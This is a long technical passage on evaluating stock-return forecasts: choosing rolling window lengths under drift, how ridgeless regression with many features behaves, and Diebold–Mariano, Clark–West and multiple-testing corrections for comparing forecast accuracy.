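Using a 12-month window instead of a 78-month one raises the mean squared forecast error by about 6% of the variance of returns, and using a 240-month window raises it by nearly 2%. Researchers usually report gains no larger than this for return models, such as the 1.17% reported by Chen and colleagues. A researcher who gives a new model a 78-month window and the comparison model a 240-month window could report an improvement of that size even if the two models were identical.

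The exact window length matters less near the best value. Halving or doubling the best window raises the added error by a quarter, which is about 0.6% of the variance of returns.

The best window depends on q, which nobody knows. It is 78 months if q is 0.1% and 156 months if q is 0.05%. Even 0.1% is fast, since over ten years the mean return would typically move by about 1.1 percentage points a month, or 13 a year. Past returns help little in estimating q, because the change in return from one month to the next has a variance of 2σ² + q². With q at 0.1%, that is 40.51, of which drift contributes only 0.01. As without drift, a forecast of zero can still do better than the 78-month average. If the true mean is 0.5% a month, forecasting zero adds a squared error of only 0.25, about half what the average adds.

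The mean might also jump once instead of drifting. Suppose it changed by δ exactly 24 months ago. If the researcher uses only the returns since then, the added error is 20.25/24, or 0.84. A longer window of W months has less noise, but a fraction (W−24)/W of its returns come from before the jump, so its added error is σ²/W + δ²((W−24)/W)². For a jump of one percentage point a month, the best window is about 42 months, with an added error of 0.67. For a jump of less than 0.65 points a month (nearly 8 points a year), the best window is the longest one available. Pesaran and Timmermann made the general point in 2007 that data from before a break can still improve an estimate, as Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) recount in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*.

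### Noise from many regressors

A regression needs more data than an average does, because every coefficient brings its own estimation noise. Suppose a model has an intercept and p regressors, all variables are normally distributed and independent over time, and nothing drifts. The expected squared error of the next forecast is then the residual variance, which is the error that would remain if we knew the true coefficients, multiplied by

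(1 + 1/W)(W − 2)/(W − p − 2)

For windows of a month, a quarter, a year and five years of trading days, the multiplier is:

| Window (days) | 1 regressor | 11 regressors |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| 63 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 252 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1,260 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Estimating coefficients on eleven regressors from 21 days of data more than doubles the squared forecast error, and using 63 days still adds 24%. If the regressors are signals that truly predict 1% of the variance of returns, the researcher needs about 1,200 days before the regression forecasts better than the true mean.

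Same-day factor models can work with shorter windows. If eleven factors truly explain 40% of a stock's variance, the out-of-sample R² is about 37% with a 252-day window, 26% with 63 days and −49% with 21 days.

The choice of window can therefore determine which of two models performs better. With 63 days, an eleven-factor model matches a one-factor model only if its residual variance is 17% lower. With 252 days, a 4% reduction is enough. Large models also need longer windows when a parameter drifts. In the example of the drifting mean, adding eleven regressors with constant coefficients multiplies the noise term by about 12, which lengthens the best window from 78 months to about 270.

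### Thousands of regressors and twelve months

The formula no longer holds when p reaches W − 2. When a model has more coefficients than the window has observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the window perfectly. The researcher can still choose the set with the smallest coefficients, a method called ridgeless regression, or use ridge regression, which fits the window less closely but gives smaller coefficients.

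Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that complex models forecast the US stock market better than simple ones. They turned 15 variables, mostly those that Welch and Goyal had tested, into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features", each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the variables. Some of their rolling windows were only 12 months long, yet their market-timing strategy did well out of sample and improved as they added features.

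Adding features can reduce the error even if none of them contains any information. Let γ be the number of features per observation. If the features are uncorrelated, have equal scale and have no connection with returns, the ridgeless forecast has an added squared error of σ²/(γ − 1), according to a theorem applied in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. This doubles the squared error at γ = 2, adds 2% at γ = 50 and adds 0.1% at γ = 1,000. The error falls because the forecast moves closer to the average return over the window. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) repeats the 12-month test with 600 features, or 50 per month, because adding more does not help further in practice.

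Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that when the 12-month ridgeless regression has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the window. Each month's weight depends on how similar its predictors were to today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, and apart from a rescaling step, the similarity of two months is close to exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictors. This gives 0.84 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.20 at 0.9.

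Variables such as dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the months most similar to today are usually the most recent ones. The regression therefore puts the most weight on recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors become volatile, the distances grow and the weights shrink. Doubling the two distances above lowers the similarities to 0.49 and 0.002. The strategy therefore cuts its position in volatile times, whether or not doing so helped in the training window.

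Nagel then tested whether the regression learns anything from its 12 months of data. He added an artificial component to market returns that made them tend to reverse, so a model able to learn would bet against recent returns. The regression still gave recent returns positive weights, and its strategy had negative abnormal returns, meaning it earned less than its market exposure would explain. He also scrambled the predictors, removing most of their information about returns but preserving their persistence and the timing of their volatility. The abnormal returns were nearly the same as with the real predictors.

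*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model with the plain average of the same 12 months. With an intercept and 12,000 features, the out-of-sample R² against that average was between −2% and zero. From 1931 to 2020 the ridgeless strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for a strategy based on the 12-month average and 0.51 for holding the market. After 1975 the ridgeless strategy's ratio was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the market. In 48% of months, cross-validation chose the largest ridge penalty available, which removes practically all influence of the features. The researchers attribute the original model's success at market timing to the lack of an intercept and to features that did not have a mean of zero, which let the forecast follow the average return.

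In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) replied that the criticisms "have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which accounts for shrinkage. Another critic, Buncic, had averaged the forecasts over many random draws of the features before scoring them and found that adding features no longer helped. Nagel reports that Malamud and Kelly responded by arguing that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model.

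This reply may be right about Buncic's test, but it does not explain why the 12-month regression produces momentum positions when the data show reversals. Nagel's experiment is strong evidence that the regression does not learn from so short a window. It does not settle whether complex models can learn from several decades of data, though Nagel doubts they can. Anyone who reports good results from a short window and many features should compare them with the plain average over the same window and with an average that gives recent months more weight.

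### Choosing the model and the window together

Capponi and colleagues combine the effects of window and model in one bound. They measure a model's excess error, which is its expected squared error minus that of the best possible forecast from the same predictors. Up to constant factors, and with high probability, the excess error is at most the sum of three parts:

- Misspecification is the excess error of the best model in the chosen class, such as the best linear model. It falls as the class becomes more flexible.
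- Estimation error rises with the flexibility of the class and falls with the number of observations. For a linear model, it is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations.
- Non-stationarity is the largest difference between today's distribution of returns and predictors and the distribution in any earlier period in the window. It can only rise as the window lengthens.

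They also prove that no method can avoid the third part in the worst case. A researcher cannot use the bound to choose a window, because the constants and today's distribution are unknown.

In practice, they train many candidate models and choose between them every month. The candidates are penalised linear regressions and random forests (averages of many decision trees), trained on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and on all past data. They keep a fifth of each month's trading days for validation. To compare two candidates, they average the difference in squared error over the validation days of the last ℓ months. They choose ℓ separately for each comparison, shortening it when the average over a long stretch differs from the average over a shorter one by more than noise would explain.

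The fixed-window methods choose from the same candidates but keep the validation window ℓ constant. All of the methods can change the training window every month, so the 0.006 advantage in R² that the paper reports for 17 industry portfolios measures the gain from adapting the validation window.

| Validation data | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
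| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All past months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

The last three columns cover recessions. The adaptive procedure had the highest R² in all three, while the best fixed choice was different each time. But its lead was tiny in 2001 and 2007–09, and its large lead in 1990 comes from five months in which the 17 industries were all reacting to the same oil shock. A regime-switching model, which assumes that the market alternates between two states with a separate regression for each, had an R² of −0.026 over the whole period, worse than a forecast of zero.

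Some of the predictors are monthly, and the researchers assign each month's value to every trading day in that month. Unless they first lagged the values by a month, a forecast for an early day would use information from later in the month. This needs checking before anyone relies on the level of these figures. A leak would probably affect the ranking of the methods less, because they all use the same predictors.

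### Selecting a window or averaging several

Li and colleagues select windows for forecasts of risk, such as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. At each date, they estimate the forecast on windows of many lengths. They accept a long window only if its estimate fits the data in every shorter window almost as well as the shorter window's own estimate does. They set the tolerance by resampling the data in the shorter window many times, re-estimating the forecast each time and measuring how much worse the fit typically becomes by chance. They then use the longest window that passes. The method usually beat fixed windows, though not in every simulation, and reacted faster to the crises of 2008 and 2020.

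Such a rule works less well for average returns, because shifts in volatility are much easier to detect than shifts in the mean. With σ = 4.5%, the difference between two 24-month averages has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point jump in the mean monthly return would usually go unnoticed.

Choosing the window by its past forecast errors has the same problem. In the drifting-mean example, the squared error of the 78-month window is 0.36 lower than that of the 240-month window. The monthly difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 6.6, so a researcher with a single asset would need roughly 1,300 months, more than a century, to reach a t-statistic of 2. Using many assets helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Reporting whichever window did best over the evaluation period is no better than choosing K that way, although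 some significance tests account for a search over many windows.

Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed combining forecasts from different windows, which avoids having to choose one. If the researcher averages the forecasts from a 24-month and a 240-month window, again with a drifting mean, the added error is 0.55, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for the two windows separately and 0.52 for the best single window. Averaging reduces the noise from the short window and some of the error that drift causes in the long one. The best possible weights, which decline exponentially with the age of a return, would give about 0.46, but calculating them requires knowing q.

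Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, found that a medium-sized rolling window worked best for inflation and volatility, whose past values influence them for a long time. For returns, averaging forecasts across window lengths seems to me the safer default than selecting a single length, since the data can hardly identify the best one.

Most rules for choosing the window length assume that the researcher observes the explanatory variables. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) studies regressions on factors that the researcher must first estimate from N other series. Cluster indices are factors of this kind when the clusters come from past returns. Estimating the factors adds an error of order 1/√N, which no choice of window can remove, and a second error that falls as the window lengthens but rises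 again once drift in the factor loadings dominates. Djogbenou's rule fits a more flexible model, which lets the coefficients and loadings drift, on a much longer pilot window. It then picks the window whose forecast is closest to that model's. The rule substantially reduced forecast errors in simulations, but he has not applied it to market data.

### Refitting, and fitting the rivals as carefully

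A model refitted every s periods uses coefficients that are on average (s − 1)/2 periods older than if it were refitted every period. If the coefficients drift as a random walk, this adds q²(s − 1)/2 to the forecast error. In the example of the drifting mean, refitting once a year instead of every month adds 0.055, about a tenth of the error that the best window adds. When drift is slow, the refit interval matters much less than the window length.

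Audrino and Chassot found the opposite for daily volatility. Their linear model forecasts a stock's volatility tomorrow from its average volatility over the last day, the last five days and the last 22 days. Between 2016 and 2021, windows of two to four years gave similar results with daily refitting, but refitting every two or five days made the forecasts substantially worse. Slow drift cannot explain the worse forecasts, because if the best window is 630 days, the formula above implies that refitting every five days raises the added error by only 0.5%. The coefficients may change far more abruptly than a random walk, or the forecasts between refits may have used older volatility figures as well as older coefficients. Anyone measuring the effect of the refit interval should check that every forecast uses the latest signals.

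Zhang and colleagues had earlier refitted all their models only every 250 days and found that machine learning forecast better than the linear model. Audrino and Chassot instead refitted the same linear model every day on the latest 630 days and tested it from January 2022 to late 2023. With an index of expected market volatility as an extra input, the linear model had an average squared error of 0.419 across 1,445 stocks, compared with 0.460 for a random forest and 0.568 for a neural network.

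But they fitted their machine-learning models only once, on data from 2016 to 2020, tuned them on 2021 and did not refit them during the test. They explain that refitting these models every day would take about 460 times as long, but that figure assumes retuning them every day too. Their random forest took 13 seconds per stock to try 27 settings, or about half a second per setting. Refitting it daily with the setting already chosen would have taken under four minutes per stock, or about 90 hours for all the stocks. Refitting it every quarter would have taken under two hours for all of them. The linear model refitted daily beat machine learning fitted once, but the test doesn't show which would win if both were kept up to date.

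For a fair comparison, the researcher should choose each model's window from the same list, by the same procedure, using only past data. The chosen windows should be allowed to differ, since forcing 63 days on both a one-factor and an eleven-factor model favours the one-factor model. A model that clusters the assets before running a regression needs two lookbacks, one for each step. If one model is too slow to refit every day, the researcher can also run the faster model at the slower one's refit interval to see how much of the difference in results comes from refitting more often.

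Forecasts from different window lengths must also be compared over the same dates, because a longer window delays the first forecast. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* begins its tests in 1931 for the 12-month window, 1935 for the 60-month window and 1940 for the 120-month window. Models with the same window are still tested on the same months, but a comparison of the three windows would have to start all of them in 1940, because the earlier tests include different parts of the 1930s.

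## Testing whether a difference in error is more than noise

Even when two models forecast equally well, one will almost always have a lower error over a finite period. Most researchers test whether the difference is more than noise with a statistic that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, or with a later version of it.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The calculation starts from the loss difference d in each of the P periods of the evaluation period. Here d is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, so a positive value favours the model. (The two-month example of a rolling window subtracted the other way round.) If the two methods are equally accurate, d has an expected value of zero, and the statistic measures how far its average, d̄, is from zero:

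DM = √P · d̄ / ω̂

The denominator ω̂ is the square root of the long-run variance, which is the variance of d plus twice its autocovariances (the covariances between d and its own earlier values). For forecasts h periods ahead, Diebold and Mariano include the first h − 1 of these:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

For one-month forecasts, the standard error of the average difference in error uses only the variance of the differences, γ̂₀. For monthly forecasts of the next twelve months' return, it also uses eleven autocovariances, because the forecast targets overlap. With many periods, the test statistic for two equally accurate methods falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

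Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, points out that regressing d on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation, gives the same statistic. The statistic requires only that the mean, variance and autocovariances of d stay the same over time. It doesn't depend on how the forecasts were made, so it works as well for forecasts from a survey of economists as for those from a regression.

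With few periods, the statistic exceeds 1.96 too often. The usual correction replaces √P with √(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) sets out this correction.

Suppose twelve one-month forecasts give loss differences of −2.25, 3.75, 1, −0.5, 2, 0.5, −1, 3, 1.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 0. The first two come from the earlier example, with the sign reversed. The average is 0.75 and the variance is 3.22, so ω̂ is 1.79. The corrected statistic is √11 × 0.75/1.79 = 1.39, which is below the threshold of 2.20 for eleven degrees of freedom. The model had the lower error in seven months and the higher error in four, but a result like this could easily be luck.

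The formula becomes fragile at longer horizons. If the same twelve numbers had come from overlapping two-month forecasts, the formula would include their first autocovariance, which is −1.60 because good and bad months happened to alternate. Adding twice that figure to the variance would leave only 0.02, and the statistic would jump to about 16. The estimated variance can even be negative. Harvey and colleagues simulated forecasts six periods ahead and got a negative estimate in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and in more than 40% of samples of eight.

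One solution is to give the autocovariances weights that decline with the lag, which keeps the variance estimate from going negative. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, add thresholds that allow for error in that estimate. With 128 forecasts and weights that reach zero at the fifth lag, the 5% threshold is 2.08 instead of 1.96. When they retested professional forecasters of the US and euro-area economies against a forecast of no change, part of the forecasters' apparent advantage disappeared.

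Rolling windows cause autocorrelation too, even in one-month forecasts. Successive windows share almost all their data, so an estimation error in one window persists in the next. McCracken's (2019) simulation study, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that for a window of R observations the correlation extends over R − 1 lags. The effect on the test was small for forecasts one period ahead. At a nominal rate of 5%, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 3% to 7% of the time, or 9% with only 25 forecasts. For forecasts twelve periods ahead, it did so as often as 20% of the time.

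### When one model contains the other

Comparisons of return models usually involve nested models, in which the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. For example, the benchmark might forecast the historical mean, while the larger model adds a dividend ratio. If the ratio has no predictive value, its true coefficient is zero and the two models are the same. But the estimated coefficient will not be exactly zero, which adds noise to the larger model's forecast.

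Call the benchmark's forecast f₁, its error e₁, and the larger model's forecast f₂. The larger model's error is e₁ − (f₂ − f₁), and squaring it gives

d = e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)²

When the extra predictors are useless, the gap between the forecasts is uncorrelated with e₁, so 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) averages zero. That leaves minus the squared gap, which is never positive, so the larger model should have the higher average squared error.

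If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.5% and a true mean of zero, the squared error of a 60-month average as an estimate of that mean averages 20.25/60, or 0.34. The average's expected out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero is therefore −1.7%. For a model with k useless coefficients, estimated on W months and tested on P months, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is centred on about −½√(kP/W) rather than zero. With 60 months of estimation and 240 of testing, that is −1 for one coefficient and −3.3 for eleven. A good model would have to reduce forecast error by more than estimating its coefficients adds before it could show any advantage.

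Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the handicap by adding the squared gap back to each loss difference:

adjusted d = e₁² − e₂² + (f₂ − f₁)²

The researcher then calculates an ordinary t-statistic for the average of the adjusted values. The test is one-sided because only a positive average is evidence for the larger model. The thresholds are 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level, but they are approximate because the statistic does not exactly follow a normal distribution. In 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, the test at the 10% level typically rejected the null hypothesis about 8% of the time. Without the adjustment, it typically did so less than 1% of the time.

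In the first two months of the example above, the regression and the historical mean differed by half a percentage point. If they differed by that much in all twelve months, the adjustment would add 0.25 to every loss difference. The average would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, and the statistic would rise from 1.39 to 1.85. That passes the 5% threshold, but twelve months are too few to rely on the result.

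The adjusted loss difference equals 2e₁(f₂ − f₁). When the benchmark forecast is zero, this is 2rf₂, twice the profit on a position of size f₂ in an asset with return r. The Clark–West test then checks whether buying in proportion to the forecast, and selling short when it was negative, would have made money on average.

A model can pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than the benchmark. Suppose a predictor truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns and the researcher estimates its coefficient on 120 months. Estimation noise adds 1/120 of the variance, or 0.83%, to the mean squared error, so the expected out-of-sample R² is about −0.3%. With enough test months, the Clark–West statistic would become significant while R² stayed negative. This would be evidence that the predictor is related to returns, but the benchmark, or the same model with a longer estimation window,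 would still give better forecasts.

### How many months a real signal needs

The test periods in most studies of returns are too short to detect signals of realistic strength. To see how short, suppose the model knows the true coefficients. The return, measured from the benchmark forecast, is r = f + u, where f is the model's forecast relative to the benchmark and u is unpredictable. The benchmark's error is r and the model's is u, so

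d = r² − u² = f² + 2fu

Let R² be the share of the variance σ² that f explains, and let ρ be the square root of R². Then d has a mean of R²σ² and a standard deviation of about 2ρσ², since f² is tiny next to 2fu. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore about √P · ρ/2. The Clark–West adjustment adds another f² to d, which doubles the mean and barely changes the standard deviation, so the expected Clark–West statistic is about √P · ρ.

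| True monthly R² | Months until the expected DM statistic is 1.96 | Months until the expected Clark–West statistic is 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,070 | 770 |
| 1% | 1,540 | 380 |
| 2% | 770 | 190 |
| 5% | 310 | 77 |

For an R² of 0.5%, the plain test needs 256 years of data and the adjusted test needs 64 years, or about 770 months. Using the one-sided threshold of 1.645 reduces the 770 months to about 540. At these sample sizes, the expected test statistic equals the threshold, so the test misses the signal half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many months as the table gives.

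Estimating the coefficient makes predictability harder to detect. With a 120-month window and an R² of 0.5%, the expected Clark–West statistic reaches 1.96 only after about 2,050 months. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic never reaches it, because the expected loss difference is negative.

Switching to daily data does not help if the signal changes slowly. A monthly R² of 0.5% corresponds to a daily R² of roughly 0.024%, and having 21 times as many observations with 1/21 of the R² gives the same test statistic.

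Comparisons of same-day risk models need less data because the factors explain much of the return, which makes the gain larger relative to the noise. If one set of factors explains 37% of a stock's daily variance and another explains 36% because it adds unrelated noise to the fitted return, the plain test's expected statistic reaches 1.96 after about 970 trading days, just under four years.

Holding back data also reduces a test's power. Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, studied a widely used out-of-sample statistic for nested regressions with an expanding window. They proved that in large samples it equals, up to a constant, the difference between two ordinary test statistics for the extra coefficients, one calculated from all the data and the other from the initial estimation period. Subtracting the second discards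 evidence, so a researcher who uses the first three quarters of the data for initial estimation needs 73% more observations to reach the same power as one who uses only the first quarter.

### Testing a model or a way of forecasting

Whether out-of-sample tests are worth using despite their weakness depends on what the researcher wants to compare. In 1996 the econometrician Kenneth West developed a theory for testing models at their population coefficients, the values that estimates would approach with unlimited data. In that framework, two nested models are equally accurate when the larger model's extra coefficients are exactly zero.

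Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare whole forecasting methods, including the model, the estimation procedure and the window length. If the window is too short to estimate a large, correct model well, a simpler model is the better choice for forecasting next month, even if it is wrong. Their theory keeps the window length fixed as the evaluation period grows, so estimation error does not vanish. The Diebold–Mariano statistic can then follow a normal distribution even for nested models.

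The historical mean illustrates the difference. *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2012) compares a forecast of zero with the average of the last W returns. In West's framework, the two are equally accurate only if the true mean μ is zero. In Giacomini and White's, they are equally accurate if μ² = σ²/W, which for the US market gives the break-even window of about ten years. A forecast of zero should therefore beat a five-year average but lose to a twenty-year average. Each result is correct for its own window length, and both are consistent with a positive average market premium.

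Clark and McCracken built a bootstrap test for expanding windows. It simulates new samples from the estimated models to test whether forecasts from nested models are equally accurate with the data at hand.

Diebold objects to most of this work. He and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts that a researcher is given, and he thinks economists have misused it to choose between models they estimate themselves. Someone who has the models and all the data can compare the models without discarding any data, either by testing the extra coefficients on the full sample or by using an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient to the in-sample error. He also considers it largely false that out-of-sample tests protect against overfitting, since a researcher can try different start dates for the evaluation period as well as different models.

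His argument is strong for testing whether a coefficient is zero, but weaker for judging how well a whole procedure would have forecast. A full-sample test of the coefficients does not show whether an estimate from 60 months of data is accurate enough to be useful. Information criteria do address that, but they require a count of the coefficients, and there is no obvious count for a procedure that regroups 500 stocks every month or averages hundreds of decision trees.

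Hansen and Timmermann dispute Diebold's view of overfitting in their *Comment* on his paper (2015). They simulated 50 observations of a variable that nothing predicts and let a researcher choose the best regression with four predictors from a pool. In-sample, a single regression had a 5% chance of passing the test, but the best regression from a pool of 25 predictors had a chance above 70%. Out-of-sample, with the same threshold, the best regression's chance reached 5% only when the pool had 20 predictors, which meant trying 4,845 regressions. Estimation noise puts every useless regression at a disadvantage out-of-sample, so few of them pass by luck.

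Hansen and Timmermann point out that this protection weakens when the researcher compensates larger models for their complexity, as Clark and West do. A significant Clark–West statistic is therefore good evidence for one predictor chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence for the best of many predictors. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting in-sample results too, because if a model fits poorly in-sample but does well out-of-sample, the out-of-sample result is probably luck.

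### Can two methods be exactly equal?

Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter test of whether anything known at date t helps predict which method will do better at t + 1. The researcher regresses d on variables known in advance, such as the previous value of d. If the methods are equally accurate at every date, all the coefficients, including the constant, should be zero.

This hypothesis almost never holds exactly. Let m be the expected return given everything known at date t. The expected loss difference is then

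(m − f₁)² − (m − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2m − f₁ − f₂)

If the forecasts differ, this is zero only when m is halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. McCracken (2020), in a second paper called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, uses inflation forecasts from three banks to illustrate how odd the condition is. If Morgan Stanley's forecast is as accurate as both J.P. Morgan's and Goldman Sachs's at every date, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always publish the same number.

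McCracken constructed an artificial series to show that the hypothesis can hold. A good test should nearly always reject a hypothesis that is nearly always false, but in his simulations the test had little power. With up to 175 forecasts, it often rejected false hypotheses at about the same low rate as true ones.

The test of average accuracy has a less demanding null hypothesis, which doesn't require m to lie halfway between the forecasts at every date. But that hypothesis still holds only if the window length happens to make μ² equal to σ²/W. In McCracken's 2019 simulations of this test with rolling windows, rejection rates were generally below 20%, except with 1,000 forecasts.

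He also found a serious problem with the fixed scheme, in which the researcher estimates the coefficients once. Giacomini and White had thought that their theory covered this scheme. If the single estimate of the mean is off by ε, that error affects every forecast, so as P grows the average loss difference approaches μ² − ε² instead of zero, and the test statistic grows without limit. This happens even when μ² = σ²/W, which makes the two methods equally accurate on average across estimation samples. The loss differences in this example have a constant mean, variance and autocovariances, which Diebold had argued is enough for the test to be valid. But the autocovariances never fade, so a longer evaluation period does not average out the error in the single estimate.

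If a researcher estimates a partition once and then freezes it, a long evaluation period can show that this partition forecasts better than an alternative, but not that partitions estimated this way usually do.

The rolling test can still be useful despite these criticisms, because researchers rarely need to know whether two methods are exactly equal. To find out whether a model is better than the benchmark, they can use a one-sided test, in which equality is only the boundary between better and worse. An interval for the average loss difference is more informative. In the twelve-month example, the average is 0.75 and the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to 1.94. The data are compatible with both a small loss of accuracy and a large gain, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the two methods are equally good.

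### Hundreds of stocks on the same day

A test on 500 stocks over 1,000 days produces 500,000 loss differences, but they are not independent, because stocks move together and a single event can cause errors on many of them at once. If oil prices jump and neither model has an oil factor, for example, both will mispredict the returns of energy companies that day. If the researcher treats the loss differences as independent, almost any difference between two models will look significant.

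If the loss differences of any two stocks on the same day have a correlation of c, the variance of the day's average across N stocks is 1 + (N − 1)c times what it would be if the stocks were independent. For N = 500 and c = 0.05 this is about 26, so the true standard error is 5.1 times the one that assumes independence, and a t-statistic of 10 falls to about 2. Adding more stocks hardly helps, because the average over any number of stocks with this correlation is no more precise than an average over 20 independent ones.

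The simplest remedy is to average the loss difference across all the stocks for each day, then apply the Diebold–Mariano statistic to the resulting series of 1,000 daily averages. The variance of this series already reflects the correlation between stocks, so the researcher does not have to estimate c. Allowing for correlation only within groups of stocks is riskier because it ignores any correlation between groups, and estimating the groups from the errors themselves adds another bias.

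The average also depends on how the researcher weights the stocks. With squared errors, a stock with a daily volatility of 4% counts about 16 times as much as one with a volatility of 1%, so a few volatile companies can determine the result. Dividing each stock's loss difference by its variance in the estimation window gives the stocks similar weight. The weights should not use data from the test period, because that would be a leak, just as full-sample scaling is.

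Many papers count the stocks for which one model is significantly better. At the 5% level, about 25 of 500 stocks should pass a one-sided test by chance. If the stocks were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about 5, and a count of 50 would be overwhelming evidence. If the stocks' test statistics have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 13, and 50 is only about two standard deviations above 25.

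### The best of many tries

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate for one comparison chosen in advance. If a researcher tries 15 useless variants of a model and their test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of variants tried. With 15 variants, the best one needs a p-value below 0.33%, which for a one-sided test means a t-statistic above about 2.7.

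This correction is too strict when the variants resemble one another, as versions of one model with different numbers of clusters do. In 2000 Halbert White proposed the "reality check", which takes the resemblance into account:

1. Calculate the series of loss differences between the benchmark and every variant, and record the largest average.
2. Draw a new sample of dates at random, with replacement, in blocks of consecutive dates. Use the same dates for every variant, which preserves the correlation between variants and over time.
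3. Subtract each variant's original average from its average in the new sample, so that no variant has a true advantage. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the largest result exceeds the one from step 1.

The penalty is small if all 15 variants are nearly identical, because the largest average then behaves almost like a single average, and it is close to Bonferroni's if the variants are unrelated. With White's method, adding very poor variants can make a good one look less significant. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement reduces this effect.

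The reality check requires a benchmark. When there isn't a natural one, the researcher can use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011. This procedure tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest, stopping when it can no longer reject. The surviving set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With noisy returns, the set often contains most of the models because the data can barely distinguish between them.

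These methods work only if the researcher includes every variant tried, even those abandoned early. They also cannot account for attempts by other researchers who worked on the same returns.

### Searching over windows and start dates

Researchers can also try many window lengths without reporting the search. Inoue and Rossi (2011) report in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that published tests of exchange-rate models used windows of 42 to 216 observations, and that most papers reported only one window. Reporting only the best of many windows exaggerates predictability, but testing a single arbitrary window may miss real predictability that appears only with shorter or longer ones.

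Inoue and Rossi calculate the test statistic for every window length between 15% and 85% of the sample. They then compare either the largest value or the average with a threshold derived for that summary. The threshold for the largest value is higher than the usual one because using the largest value is like reporting only the best window. When they applied the tests to exchange rates, they found stronger evidence of predictability, which suggests that some earlier studies had used unsuitable windows.

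For windows of a fixed length, the test uses the smallest absolute statistic across the lengths tried rather than the largest. In Giacomini and White's framework, two methods that are equally accurate at one window length will generally not be at another, as the example of the historical mean shows. The researcher should therefore conclude that the methods differ in accuracy at every length tried only if the statistic is significant at each one.

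The start of the evaluation period matters in a similar way. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) considers a researcher who tries every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and reports the smallest p-value. For a model with one useless extra coefficient, a test at the 5% level then gives a false positive about 15% of the time, and more often for larger models. The false positives tend to come from late start dates. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample still raises the false positive rate above 10%.

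Searching over start dates tends to produce spurious results in short evaluation periods, whereas real predictability is easier to detect in long ones, where the test has more power. An impressive result from the last few years of a long sample is therefore suspect, unless the researcher chose the start date for a reason unrelated to the results, such as the training cutoff of a language model. Hansen and Timmermann propose a test based on the smallest p-value over all start dates. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, that p-value has to be around 1% or lower. A simpler rule is to begin the evaluation as soon as the longest estimation window is full.

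### Plotting the loss difference

A t-statistic doesn't show when the gains occurred, so the researcher should also plot the cumulative loss difference, the running total of d from the start of the evaluation period. The line rises when the model beats the benchmark and falls when it does worse. In the twelve-month example the line ends at 9, and one month contributes 3.75, more than 40% of the total.

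A line that rises steadily is stronger evidence than one with a single jump, even if both end at the same height. The gains from accounting accruals in 2000–2002 and from Capponi and colleagues' adaptive method in 1990 would both appear as jumps.

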